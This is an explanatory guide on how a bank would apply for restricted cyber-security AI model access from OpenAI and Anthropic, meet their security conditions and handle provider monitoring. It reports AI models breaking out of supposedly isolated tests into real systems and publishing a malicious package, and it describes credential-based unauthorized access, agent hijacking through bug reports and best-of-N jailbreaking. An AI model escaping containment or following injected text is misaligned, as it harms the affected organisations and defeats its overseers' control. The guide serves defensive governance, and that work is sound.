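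A defensive tier would cover the 12 malware tasks, and an offensive tier would cover the 7 exploits. Because there are so few exploits to write, the bank could apply only for the defensive tier and hire a testing firm to write them. Anthropic then expects the testing firm to apply, and the firm also needs approval to use the model for clients.

The lowest access level that fits each kind of work looks roughly like this:

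| Task at the bank | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Review its own code and patch known flaws | No approval needed | Standard use |
| Analyse malware found on a laptop | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Write an exploit for its own payments service | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |
| Attack a payment network between banks, with permission | Specialized Access | Daybreak Red, with extra limits |

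The bank shouldn't apply for a higher tier just in case it needs one. If an outsider hijacks the patching agent through a bug report, they can use any capability the provider has unlocked for that agent. It is therefore safer to run agents that read outsiders' text on a model with standard safeguards, and to have a few employees use the restricted version in a separate environment.

Claude Security, the code scanner that doesn't require such an application, returns each Mythos finding with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, but users can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic argues that direct access is the most dangerous because it lets a malicious user steer the model, whereas a user who receives only a patch has much less to misuse.

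How much the bank would gain from direct access is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) gives the example of Booz Allen, a US consultancy, where one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight live systems in 12 days. Booz Allen says a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. But this compares the model with human labour, not with a generally available model, so the bank can't use it to judge what the restricted model adds.

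### An application to OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber security, has had two tiers above standard use since August 2026. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and exploit development, and gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for cyber security.

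Blue, the middle of the three access levels, helped little with such work in an internal OpenAI test. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports that the test used requests for things like chains of exploits and ways around a login. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them under standard use and 2 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model open only to Red customers, completed 95 percent. That model has both looser safeguards and extra training, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the access tier. The test also didn't measure Blue's value for the defensive work it is meant for.

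Blue's effect also depends on the model. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but several more recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Blue approval would therefore not reduce refusals for the bank if it chose the newest model.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the steps for an organisation:

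1. The bank fills in an intake form. OpenAI may ask about its security capabilities, the work it plans and the account it expects to use.
2. Persona, a company that verifies identities, emails the contact named on the form and asks for a "Know Your Business" check, which establishes that the applicant is the business it claims to be.
3. OpenAI carries out its own checks of eligibility and suitability.
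4. OpenAI tells the bank which tier, users, models and products it has approved. Approval for Blue doesn't include Red.
5. An administrator at the bank turns the access on for the approved staff or projects, since it is off by default, and the team tries it on a small task.

The application form, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, also asks whether the applicant is a government entity or is applying in support of work for one. A bank that processes benefit payments for a ministry should decide how to answer before it starts, because OpenAI warns that inaccurate information can delay an application or cause it to fail. OpenAI's onboarding guide gives no target time for a decision. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cyber security more broadly. The last criterion presumably favours a maker of widely used software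 over a bank that protects only itself.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026, requires a further approval on top of Red. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in its safety framework. It opened the model to selected Red customers first and planned to add the rest over the following weeks. Early users include Mozilla and Cisco. A bank planning a project around the model needs an approval that names GPT-6 Cyber.

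For the first test, OpenAI suggests asking the model for a local demonstration of a published flaw in React, a common library for building web pages. If the model refuses, the bank may still have access. The engineer could be using a key from the wrong project, or OpenAI could be blocking the request even for approved customers.

### An application to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026 Anthropic ran two programmes, Project Glasswing and the original Cyber Verification Program. The latter reduced safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic then merged the two into one programme with three tiers. All three tiers include Mythos models but differ in how much the safeguards still block.

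Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and vulnerability triage and validation. Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can apply. Applicants complete an identity or business check, describe their security work, accept the terms and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives a target of two days for a decision.

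Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and they have to show that they already do this work. For its in-house red team (employees who attack the bank's systems with permission), the bank would need:

- proof of a security programme, such as the cyber security section of its latest annual report or a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard
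- the team's name, its leader and its approximate size
- confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- evidence of skill, such as testers' certifications, public research or an internal test report with the sensitive parts blacked out
- its listing in a sector registry, if it applies as an operator of critical infrastructure.

The name on each document has to match the applicant's. If a bank's IT subsidiary holds the ISO certificate but the parent company applies, the reviewer can't easily connect the two. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. An applicant that qualifies for Defense Access can use it while waiting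 for the Red Team decision.

Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight systems and the networks that transfer money between banks. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target time for the review. Operating critical infrastructure doesn't qualify an organisation by itself. The bank would have to show that it has the authority to test such a system and list what it can't do with Red Team Access. A bank that only sends payments through a transfer network probably couldn't show that it has this authority.

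Anthropic has published one measurement of how much the access tiers change what its safeguards block. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out attacks in several stages, with five attempts at each of 10 challenges. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Because the benchmark consists of attacks, it doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks defensive work such as malware analysis, which the bank would also want to know.

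Some activity is prohibited in every access tier, including denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops responding. Banks sometimes test their own defences against such attacks, but they would need another tool for that even with the highest level of approval.

The programme doesn't loosen the safeguards on biology either. If a drug company's security team gets Red Team Access, the company's laboratory staff will still face Anthropic's blocks on biological research. They would have to raise that with Anthropic separately, because skill at penetration testing isn't evidence that someone can be trusted with questions about pathogens.

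### Comparing the two programmes

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicant** | Blue: individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations. Red: organisations only | Defense: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only |
| **Purpose** | Blue: defensive work. Red: authorised attacks, exploit development and vulnerability research | Defense: defensive work. Red Team: authorised attacks and exploit development. Specialized: authorised attacks on critical systems |
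| **Evidence** | Identity or business check; capabilities and planned work; more on request | Identity or business check; description of the work. Red Team: also proof of the team's record. Specialized: also proof of authority, and reasons why Red Team isn't enough |
| **Customer-facing use** | Not allowed under Daybreak; OpenAI has a separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |

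Anthropic tells applicants in more detail than OpenAI what to prepare, so the bank can estimate its chances before it applies. OpenAI decides more during the review, which could help an unusual applicant but makes planning harder.

### Approval for a named organisation

Both companies tie approval to a particular customer account. OpenAI approves a specific organisation, workspace (the account a company's staff share) and project, and a key from any other project doesn't give access. Anthropic accepts one application for each Claude organisation, and treats a company's ordinary Claude account and its developer account as separate organisations. If the bank applies from its ordinary account but runs its agents on its developer account, the approval won't cover them.

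The same goes for a company the bank acquires. If the bank buys a small lender with its own Claude account, the lender's engineers can't rely on the bank's approval for work in that account, even if they now sit in the same office.

A purchase doesn't guarantee approval either, as OpenAI states. The bank's purchasing department should not commit to a year of spending on a restricted model before the provider approves the bank. If it must sign first, it can ask for a clause that lets it cancel or move the money to other models if the application fails.

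### Internal and external use

By default, approval covers an organisation's internal security work. Whether a project counts as internal depends on whose system the organisation is testing, who benefits and who can direct the model. At the example bank, the rules apply differently to these three projects.

**Scanning the bank's own code** is internal use under both programmes, and much of it needs no approval. But agents can make it unclear whether a use is internal. OpenAI doesn't let customers build features that pass third parties' requests through Daybreak. The bank's public bug-report form feeds an agent that writes tickets, and if a ticket automatically started a Daybreak run, a stranger's request would arguably be passing through the programme. The bank can avoid the question by having an employee read the ticket and start the run.

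**Testing a supplier's system with permission.** The supplier of the bank's payroll software agrees to let the bank attack a test copy. OpenAI allows customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, though an attack would need Red access. Anthropic defines internal use as work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug hunting, and external use as work for the organisation's customers. This case doesn't clearly fit either definition, because the bank doesn't own the software and the supplier isn't its customer. Help Net Security reports that Red Team members may test systems they are authorised to assess, which suggests that permission matters more than ownership. Even so, the bank should describe the project to Anthropic and get a written answer. It also needs the supplier's written permission, naming the systems, dates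 and methods. If another company hosts the test copy, the supplier may not be entitled to give that permission alone.

Some of the bank's corporate customers would pay the bank to scan the software they use to send it payment files. OpenAI doesn't permit this under Daybreak and refers such applicants to its partner programme. Anthropic will consider two types of service once it has approved the bank for internal use. In a managed service, the bank's employees run the model and customers receive only finished reports that the employees have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use the bank's software for defensive work but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on either type within about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model, so the bank couldn't offer a chat window.

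Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product, and treats serving customers without one as grounds for removal from the programme. If an employee uses the bank's restricted access to do a customer a favour, the whole security team could lose its tools.

### Selected partners and staged releases

Before any of these tiers existed, Anthropic selected some organisations to receive restricted models. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. When Anthropic added about 150 more that June, it chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October the existing members moved to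 Specialized Access, and they don't need fresh approval for the models they already use.

Google started its Fairwind Program in September 2026 with more than 650 partners, and gives priority to governments, critical infrastructure operators and major technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants' security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams and may not share or resell it. Applicants apply through their Google Cloud account team, so a bank that uses another cloud company would first have to become a Google Cloud customer.

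Google also used Fairwind for the first release of Gemini 4 Argon, its general-purpose model for long tasks. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that selected cyber security partners got it on 30 September. Two weeks later Google opened it worldwide to paying developers and businesses, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Many organisations would need longer than those two weeks to complete the paperwork for early access. By contrast, organisations still need approval for direct access to Mythos months after its first release. Before applying, the bank should ask the provider whether the restriction is permanent or only for a testing period.

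### The dispute over gatekeeping

Many security professionals say the safeguards get in the way of their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that even researchers with approved access say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open models and remove the guardrails.

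Anthropic warns approved customers that its filters may still block permitted work while it refines them. OpenAI says vetting can give more defenders access to riskier capabilities, but admits that it won't prevent all misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who called OpenAI's two tiers "a good first step".

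If the restricted models are far ahead of those that attackers can already get, a leak would help attackers a great deal, and it is reasonable to accept some blocked work. But the blocks mostly slow down defenders if attackers have something nearly as good. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If it was right, the researchers' complaint will get stronger.

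Small and foreign firms object instead that the first rounds of access favoured organisations with enormous reach. Under Anthropic's current rules, a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one strong credential, such as recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A new firm whose founders are skilled but uncertified could fail to qualify either way. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services with few resources, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Organisations must still meet the eligibility rules to spend this money on restricted access.

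Foreign applicants for Anthropic's top tier also go through a review that involves the US government. A bank outside the United States would have to explain which sensitive payment systems it wants to attack and why. Anthropic doesn't say on its programme page what it shares with the government or whether the government can veto an applicant. It's safer for the bank to ask before it applies, because it can't edit or cancel the application afterwards. Anthropic has responded to complaints about geography by widening access in stages, and it says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need these capabilities.

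The broadest objection is to providers deciding who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders can compete. For example, JPMorganChase had Mythos in April, while a rival bank that Anthropic hadn't selected could not apply for the new tiers until October. TNW's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* adds that Anthropic based its argument for expanding access on its own unaudited assessments of the model while it was preparing to go public.

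Outside partners have also reported large numbers of verified flaws, so Anthropic's claims about Mythos don't depend entirely on its own tests. These results show that Mythos is powerful, but they don't show that Anthropic picks the right recipients. In April, Anthropic wrote that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. For now, an organisation that Anthropic turns down can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

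## Checking internal controls against a provider's conditions

If Anthropic grants the example bank Red Team Access, the bank has to meet a list of security conditions for as long as it uses the model. Most concern ordinary matters such as sign-in, laptops and staff vetting, and the bank probably has a policy on each. But a policy for 20,000 employees doesn't show that the 62 people who test the bank's systems, or their agents, follow it.

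### The conditions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic asks applicants to attest (formally declare) that they have certain controls in place. The list gets longer with each tier:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign-in** | Multi-factor; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| **API keys, in the application** | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days |
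| **API keys, when access goes live** | Must expire within seven days; none allowed after 15 December 2026 | Off | Off |
| **Accounts and devices** | No condition listed | Company-domain accounts; devices the organisation controls | The same, and managed devices with malware protection |
| **Outbound network controls** | No condition listed | Yes | Yes |
| **Background checks** | No condition listed | Yes | Yes |
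| **Users** | No default limit | Up to 75, from the named team | Up to 25, from the named team |

An API key is a secret that a program sends with every request to prove that it may use the model. Anthropic's two rules on keys for Red Team Access seem to conflict. The applicant attests that it replaces its keys every week, but the restricted workspace stays inactive until an administrator turns API keys off. The rules are compatible if the attestation covers keys in the bank's other workspaces, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it does. The bank should plan to meet both rules, but building weekly key replacement for its testing agents would be wasted work, because those agents can't use keys in the restricted workspace.

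The change on 15 December brings Defense Access close to the same position. Anthropic tells applicants that it will no longer allow "static or long-lived" keys, but tells administrators that it won't allow API keys. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes all API keys as static secrets, including those that expire after three hours, so the bank should follow the stricter wording.

OpenAI publishes fewer conditions for organisations. Customers must enforce single sign-on wherever they use the Daybreak Red tier, so that every employee signs in through the company's own system. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires an address allowlist, which restricts requests through the API (the interface for programs) to network addresses the customer has registered. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists legal attestations, identity checks, account security,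 monitoring and limits on use among the company's access controls.

### A procedure for each condition

The bank can take each condition through the same five steps:

1. Rewrite the condition as a statement that somebody could prove false. "We have outbound network controls" is too vague. "A program on the testing machines can connect only to the four addresses on this list" can be tested.
2. Name the control, meaning the setting or system that makes the statement true.
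3. Name an owner who can change that setting and whom the on-call staff can reach. A committee can't be the owner.
4. Collect proof. This should include a record from the system itself and an attempt to break the rule, which has to fail.
5. Decide in advance who suspends restricted use when the control fails, who tells the provider, and what has to be true before the testers start again.

Testing with an unapproved user is the easiest step to forget. OpenAI has new customers check that a request from an approved user goes through, but a workspace that all 20,000 employees could use would pass that check. The bank should also have an employee without approval send the same request, and confirm that the model either answers with its standard safeguards or doesn't answer.

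For the eight conditions that matter most to the bank, the result might look like this:

| Condition | Control | Owner | Proof | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Hardware security keys behind single sign-on | Head of identity | Sign-in log by method; a sign-in with password and phone code fails | Block the account until the employee has a new key |
| Short-lived credentials | Ten-minute tokens; API keys off | Platform lead | List of keys and expiry dates; an expired token fails | Delete the credential and review its use |
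| Company devices | A certificate on each device, checked at sign-in | Workplace IT lead | A sign-in from a private laptop fails | End the session and inspect the device |
| Outbound network limits | A firewall that blocks every destination not on a list | Network security lead | Weekly connection attempts from the testing machines fail | Stop all agents in that environment |
| Background checks | HR clearance before anyone joins the access group | Vetting manager | Clearance dates matched to the group's members | Remove the person until HR clears them |
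| Address allowlist | An address that only the testing environment uses | Network security lead | The same request from the office network fails | Suspend the credentials and correct the list |
| Separate workspaces | A workspace with no other work in it | Owner of the provider account | A credential from another workspace gets standard safeguards | Pause testing and move the work |
| Named users | An access group tied to the red team's staff list | Head of the red team | Weekly comparison of the two lists | Remove the extra person and review their runs |

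The person responsible for a control shouldn't also judge the evidence that it works. The head of the red team, for example, has an incentive to overlook an extra tester in a busy week, so internal audit or another department should do the weekly comparison.

### Sign-in and credentials

A code from a phone is a form of multi-factor authentication, but it doesn't resist phishing. An attacker can build a copy of the sign-in page, wait for an employee to type her password and code into it, and enter both on the real page within seconds. A hardware key that follows the FIDO2 standard signs a challenge tied to the website's address. The copy has a different address, so the real site rejects the signature the attacker gets.

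A weak recovery process could undo this protection, because an attacker could phone the bank's help desk with a convincing story and get a temporary password. For individuals who use Daybreak, OpenAI turns off passwords, codes by text message and ordinary email recovery, and it doesn't accept a passkey stored in software in place of a physical key. Organisations have their own onboarding requirements instead, but the bank can still adopt the rules for individuals and give each tester a spare key.

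Programs can't press a button on a hardware key, so agents need another way to authenticate. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement for API keys. The agent's software proves its identity to the bank's own identity system, which issues a signed statement. The software then exchanges the statement with Anthropic for a temporary token, which it uses to call the model. The guided setup in Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* fills in a token lifetime of 600 seconds (10 minutes). A stolen seven-day key could work for up to 1,008 times as long.

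Short-lived tokens help less if the attacker controls the machine, because its software fetches new ones automatically. Anthropic also warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier can undermine the whole arrangement. If a configuration file at the bank contained a permanent cloud password that can produce the signed statements, the bank could truthfully attest that it has no API keys, but a thief with that file could get as many tokens as he wanted. The owner of this control therefore has to trace the credentials back to the source of the agent's identity.

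The rules that decide which program gets a token need protection too. Anthropic lets only administrators and owners change them through its API, but that permission covers the bank's whole account. If the bank keeps the rules in a code repository and reviews each change, the change history also serves as proof. OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, described in *Manage Codex workload identity with the Admin API*, is still in beta.

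The bank can keep using keys elsewhere in its Anthropic account, with a maximum life of seven days for new ones. It should replace them around the fifth day. Anthropic emails the creator one day before a seven-day key expires and sends no warning for keys with shorter lives. A program with an expired key stops working. The bank should also look for old workspace keys, which can keep working after the employee who made them has left because they belong to no particular person.

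### Devices and networks

Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to use devices that their organisation controls, and Specialized applicants to use managed devices with malware protection. Most of the bank's laptops presumably meet both standards. The bank's inventory also has to cover the servers and cloud machines on which agents run, since an unattended agent may never run on a laptop.

Outbound limits deserve the most testing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a live database and another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems. A third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic was wrong about the isolation of its own tests, so a firewall diagram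 doesn't prove that the bank's agents are contained. Someone should test the routes an agent might find, including a web request, a domain name lookup and an upload to a package library. OpenAI likewise advises customers to keep security runs away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to test the boundaries regularly, but leaves them to do this themselves.

An address allowlist limits where requests to the provider can come from, so a stolen credential won't work from a thief's home computer. It does little against misuse inside the bank if all 20,000 employees reach the internet through the same address, because the provider can't use the address to tell the red team's requests from the marketing department's. The testing environment therefore needs its own outgoing address. The backup data centre's address must also be on the list, or the bank will lose access to the model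 when an emergency forces it to move its work there.

### Workspaces and people

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers turn on restricted access in the default project or workspace of a developer account. At OpenAI, only an owner of the whole developer account, not a project owner, can enable it for a project, which makes it harder for a team to give itself access. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user and the customer can't change that, so an organisation that wants to limit it to security staff needs the Enterprise plan or a developer account.

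A default setting can also undermine separation. On OpenAI models before GPT-6.1 Terra, a request from an enabled project that doesn't specify an access level gets the highest one available. If an employee moved an ordinary script into that project for convenience, it would therefore run with reduced safeguards. The bank should have every program specify an access level, and set it to standard unless the task needs more.

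Anthropic doesn't specify on its programme page what a background check has to cover. The bank should write down what it checks, in which countries and how often, so that it's clear what the bank is attesting to. No technical test can replace this record, although the sign-in system can refuse anyone who isn't on it.

Anthropic's rule on named users lets the bank add people from the named team later without a new application. A new tester can therefore join on her first day if she has passed her checks, but a payments engineer outside the team can't use the model even for a week, however skilled he is. OpenAI also asks customers to name the person who runs the first workflow and the person who reviews it, and to keep people involved in serious findings and repairs.

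### The seat count

Red Team Access allows 75 users. Anthropic counts every administrator of the bank's Console organisation, its developer account, towards that limit, whether or not they test anything. The bank has 62 testers and 15 administrators who aren't testers, which makes 77 users, two over the limit. Every workspace then loses its restricted access until the bank is back within the limit, so all 62 testers have to stop work.

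The bank can't fix this by leaving the administrators out of the red team's workspace. Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* explains that administrators automatically join every workspace and that nobody can remove them from one. Someone who is both a tester and an administrator should need only one seat, so the sum is:

**seats = testers + administrators − people who are both**

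| Change | Seats | Seats to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | −2 |
| Two testers give up access | 75 | 0 |
| Two administrators become ordinary members | 75 | 0 |
| Eleven administrators become ordinary members | 66 | 9 |
| The red team gets its own organisation, with three testers as its only administrators | 62 | 13 |

With no seats to spare, the bank would have the same failure if it added one more administrator. A manager in another department could make a colleague an administrator on Friday evening, not knowing that this affects the red team, and the testers would lose the model for the weekend. Cutting the administrators to four is a better solution, and sensible anyway, because each of them can change settings for the whole account. The bank should then look at the seat counter in the Console. People with the billing role also have automatic permissions in every workspace. Anthropic's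 rule on seats mentions only administrators, but it would be unwise to move eleven people into the billing role without checking whether it also uses seats.

A separate organisation for the red team gives the bank the most flexibility. But the bank has to decide on this before applying, because approval for one organisation doesn't carry over to another.

The administrators also pose a problem under the rule on named users, because they get access to the restricted workspace automatically but aren't on the team the bank named. Anthropic doesn't explain how to reconcile this automatic access with the rule. The bank should give the administrators the same hardware keys and background checks as the testers and mention them in its application. Under Specialized Access, which is limited to 25 users, the 15 administrators would leave room for only ten testers.

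### Requests from unapproved staff

The seat count covers people with access to the workspace but doesn't show who is behind a request. Suppose the red team connects its agent to the bank's chat system, where any engineer can ask it to check whether a flaw is exploitable. The agent runs on the restricted model under its own identity. To the provider, the bank appears to be within its seat limit, even though several thousand employees are in effect using the model.

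This breaks OpenAI's rule that only approved internal users may have access, and it's hard to reconcile with Anthropic's limit to the named team. It also makes the agent a confused deputy. The bank can block such requests in the gateway in front of the agent by checking whether the person who started the request belongs to the access group. The check has to follow the whole chain of delegation. Otherwise, if the patching agent can call the testing agent as a tool, an engineer outside the group could get the same result by going through the patching agent.

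Other engineers who still need the red team's help can open a ticket. An approved tester reads it, decides whether the work is justified, starts the run and sends back a report. If she forwards every ticket unread, the engineers have the same access as through the chat connection, only slower. Under Anthropic's rule for services to outside customers, the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic doesn't require this among a company's own staff, but it is a usable standard there too, and a bank that keeps to it would have a good answer if asked who was using the model.

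### Contractors and subsidiaries

The best-known case of unauthorised access to Mythos involved a contractor. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, members of a private online chat group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. They used information from a leak at the AI company Mercor and the credentials of a member who was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that they guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. They reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Both articles are based on Bloomberg's reporting.

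The contractor had valid credentials, so a stronger sign-in might not have stopped him from sharing them. A device check and an allowlist might have stopped the group, if they had covered the route it used. So the bank should hold contractors to the same conditions as employees, including a bank laptop, an account on the bank's domain, a background check and an end date after which the account closes automatically.

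Anthropic requires an outside testing firm to make its own application. This rule is clear enough for a firm the bank hires for a three-week test, but less clear for a freelancer who has worked with the red team for two years and uses only the bank's equipment. The bank should get Anthropic's answer in writing before adding such a person. Many contractors don't need the model at all. For example, the temporary staff Bank of America hired for its patching work could do much of it from a list of findings.

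When subsidiaries are involved, the bank has to check whose staff use the model and whose systems they test. If the bank's leasing company applies from its own Claude organisation, it has to attest to its own controls. The parent can't attest for it unless the same sign-in system, firewall and vetting cover both companies. If the parent's red team tests the leasing company's website, the work probably counts as internal, but somebody with authority over that website still has to approve the test. If the group shares one Console organisation, an administrator at the leasing company takes up one of the red team's 75 seats.

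### Results that reach customers

The bank's red team finds a flaw in the mobile banking app, an engineer fixes it, and customers download the new version. This should be internal use, because Anthropic counts work on an organisation's own products as internal. However, its definition of external use includes security work for "a product they use", where "they" means customers, and the bank's customers use the app. The sensible reading is that securing your own product is internal, while selling or offering security work through a product is external. A bank that wants certainty can describe this case when it applies for access.

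Other cases are further from internal use. Suppose the bank adds a feature that scans each payment file a corporate customer uploads and warns the customer about suspicious code. The customer then starts the run and sees a result. Even if the bank charges nothing for the feature, it would need Anthropic's separate approval or a place in OpenAI's partner programme. In OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, partners build and test a product, including its safeguards, with OpenAI's engineers before launching it. For managed services, OpenAI has the partner's trained staff operate the model while customers receive the outcome.

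The bank can catch most of these cases by asking, for every project, whether anyone outside the bank can start a run, influence the model's instructions, or read its output before an employee has reviewed it. The bank should ask again whenever the project changes, because a report that the red team writes for internal use in March can easily become part of a customer newsletter by June.

### Surveys of readiness

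Few companies would claim to have all of this in place. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026, and 21 percent said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte describes mature governance as including clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and a full record of their actions. Seventy-four percent expected their company to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.

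All the respondents were directly involved in their organisation's AI programme. They know it well, but they were also assessing their own work, so the true share could be lower than 21 percent. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance and benefits if companies feel unprepared. The survey also didn't test the controls that a provider asks for, and a bank could have excellent hardware keys but no record of what its agents do, or the reverse.

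The AWS report of September 2026 gives less precise evidence. According to Markovic, AWS interviewed 154 executives from 128 organisations in 23 industries, confidentially and for 45 to 60 minutes each. Such interviews can explain why governance fails, for instance because review processes built for six-month IT projects delay work that takes days, but they can't show how common the failure is. The report also cites a survey of European businesses that AWS commissioned from the research firm Strand Partners. More than half of the businesses used AI, but only 24 percent had a documented approach to using it responsibly and 10 percent had a strategy for governing data. The survey includes small firms, which have less reason to write such documents than a bank whose regulator will ask for them.

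### Whether internal governance can match the provider's restrictions

If a bank passes all eight checks, its own governance may do the same job as the provider's restrictions. This depends on the condition and on whether anyone can enforce it by technical means.

| Condition | What the provider enforces | What the provider takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Anthropic keeps the workspace inactive while API keys are on | No long-lived secret sits earlier in the chain |
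| Users | Anthropic counts seats and cuts off access above the limit | Each user belongs to the named team, and nobody else sends requests through them |
| Addresses | OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from the allowlist | Only the testing environment uses the address |
| Workspaces | Neither company allows restricted access in the default one | The work inside is internal |
| Devices, outbound limits, background checks | The provider has the applicant's attestation | The controls exist and work |

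The strongest case for internal governance is in the right-hand column. Anthropic can ask the bank to attest that it has a firewall, but only the bank can make the firewall block a connection. When a tester asks for an exploit for "our payments service", the bank can look up whether it owns that service and whether anyone has authorised the test, while the provider has to guess. The bank can also be stricter than the provider. For example, OpenAI only encourages Daybreak customers to let its coding agent's auto-review check risky actions before they run, but the bank can require it. The providers' own controls have also failed, both in the contractor case and in the tests that escaped their isolation.

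However, an attestation describes the controls on the day it was signed, and controls drift. If each of the eight controls fails on 1 percent of days, independently, at least one fails on 7.7 percent of days, or about 28 days a year. The bank is also enforcing rules against itself. When the outbound limits prevent a test from finishing by its deadline, the person who can lift them works for the same company as the person who wants them lifted. A provider has no stake in that deadline, although it earns money from the bank's use of the model. The surveys don't suggest that most organisations would resist such pressure for long.

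The bank can address much of this with better engineering. Automatic daily tests shorten the time a control can stay broken unnoticed, and requiring two departments to agree before opening the firewall makes exceptions harder. Neither measure helps with the most important restriction on a dangerous model, the limit on what it will produce. Anthropic has deliberately relaxed that limit under Red Team Access, and nothing on the bank's list replaces it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model of that name as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which may prevent accidents but leaves the tester in control of the scope.

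The bank's controls can therefore match the provider's on who uses the model and from where, and exceed them on which systems the agents can reach. They can't replace the safeguards the bank has asked the provider to remove. Even with all eight controls working as designed, a tester with a hardware key, a clean background check and a bank laptop can have the model write an exploit for software that much of the banking industry uses, then photograph the screen with her phone.

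## Data retention and monitoring by the provider

No single request from the tester who photographs the exploit looks wrong, because writing exploits is her job and Red Team Access permits it. A provider would have grounds for suspicion only if it reviewed her requests together and found, for instance, three weeks of exploits for software the bank doesn't run. It can do that only if the requests have been kept.

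Many companies had zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, which meant the provider didn't store their prompts and outputs after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models, and in late November it released an early version of a replacement. OpenAI kept ZDR and added monitoring to it. The two providers' arrangements determine who can read the example bank's prompts and who has to investigate when something looks suspicious.

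### Misuse spread over many requests

A provider's filters check each request as it arrives, which lets a patient attacker keep trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests checks the 300th version as if it were the first, but anyone who sees the versions side by side can recognise the attack early.

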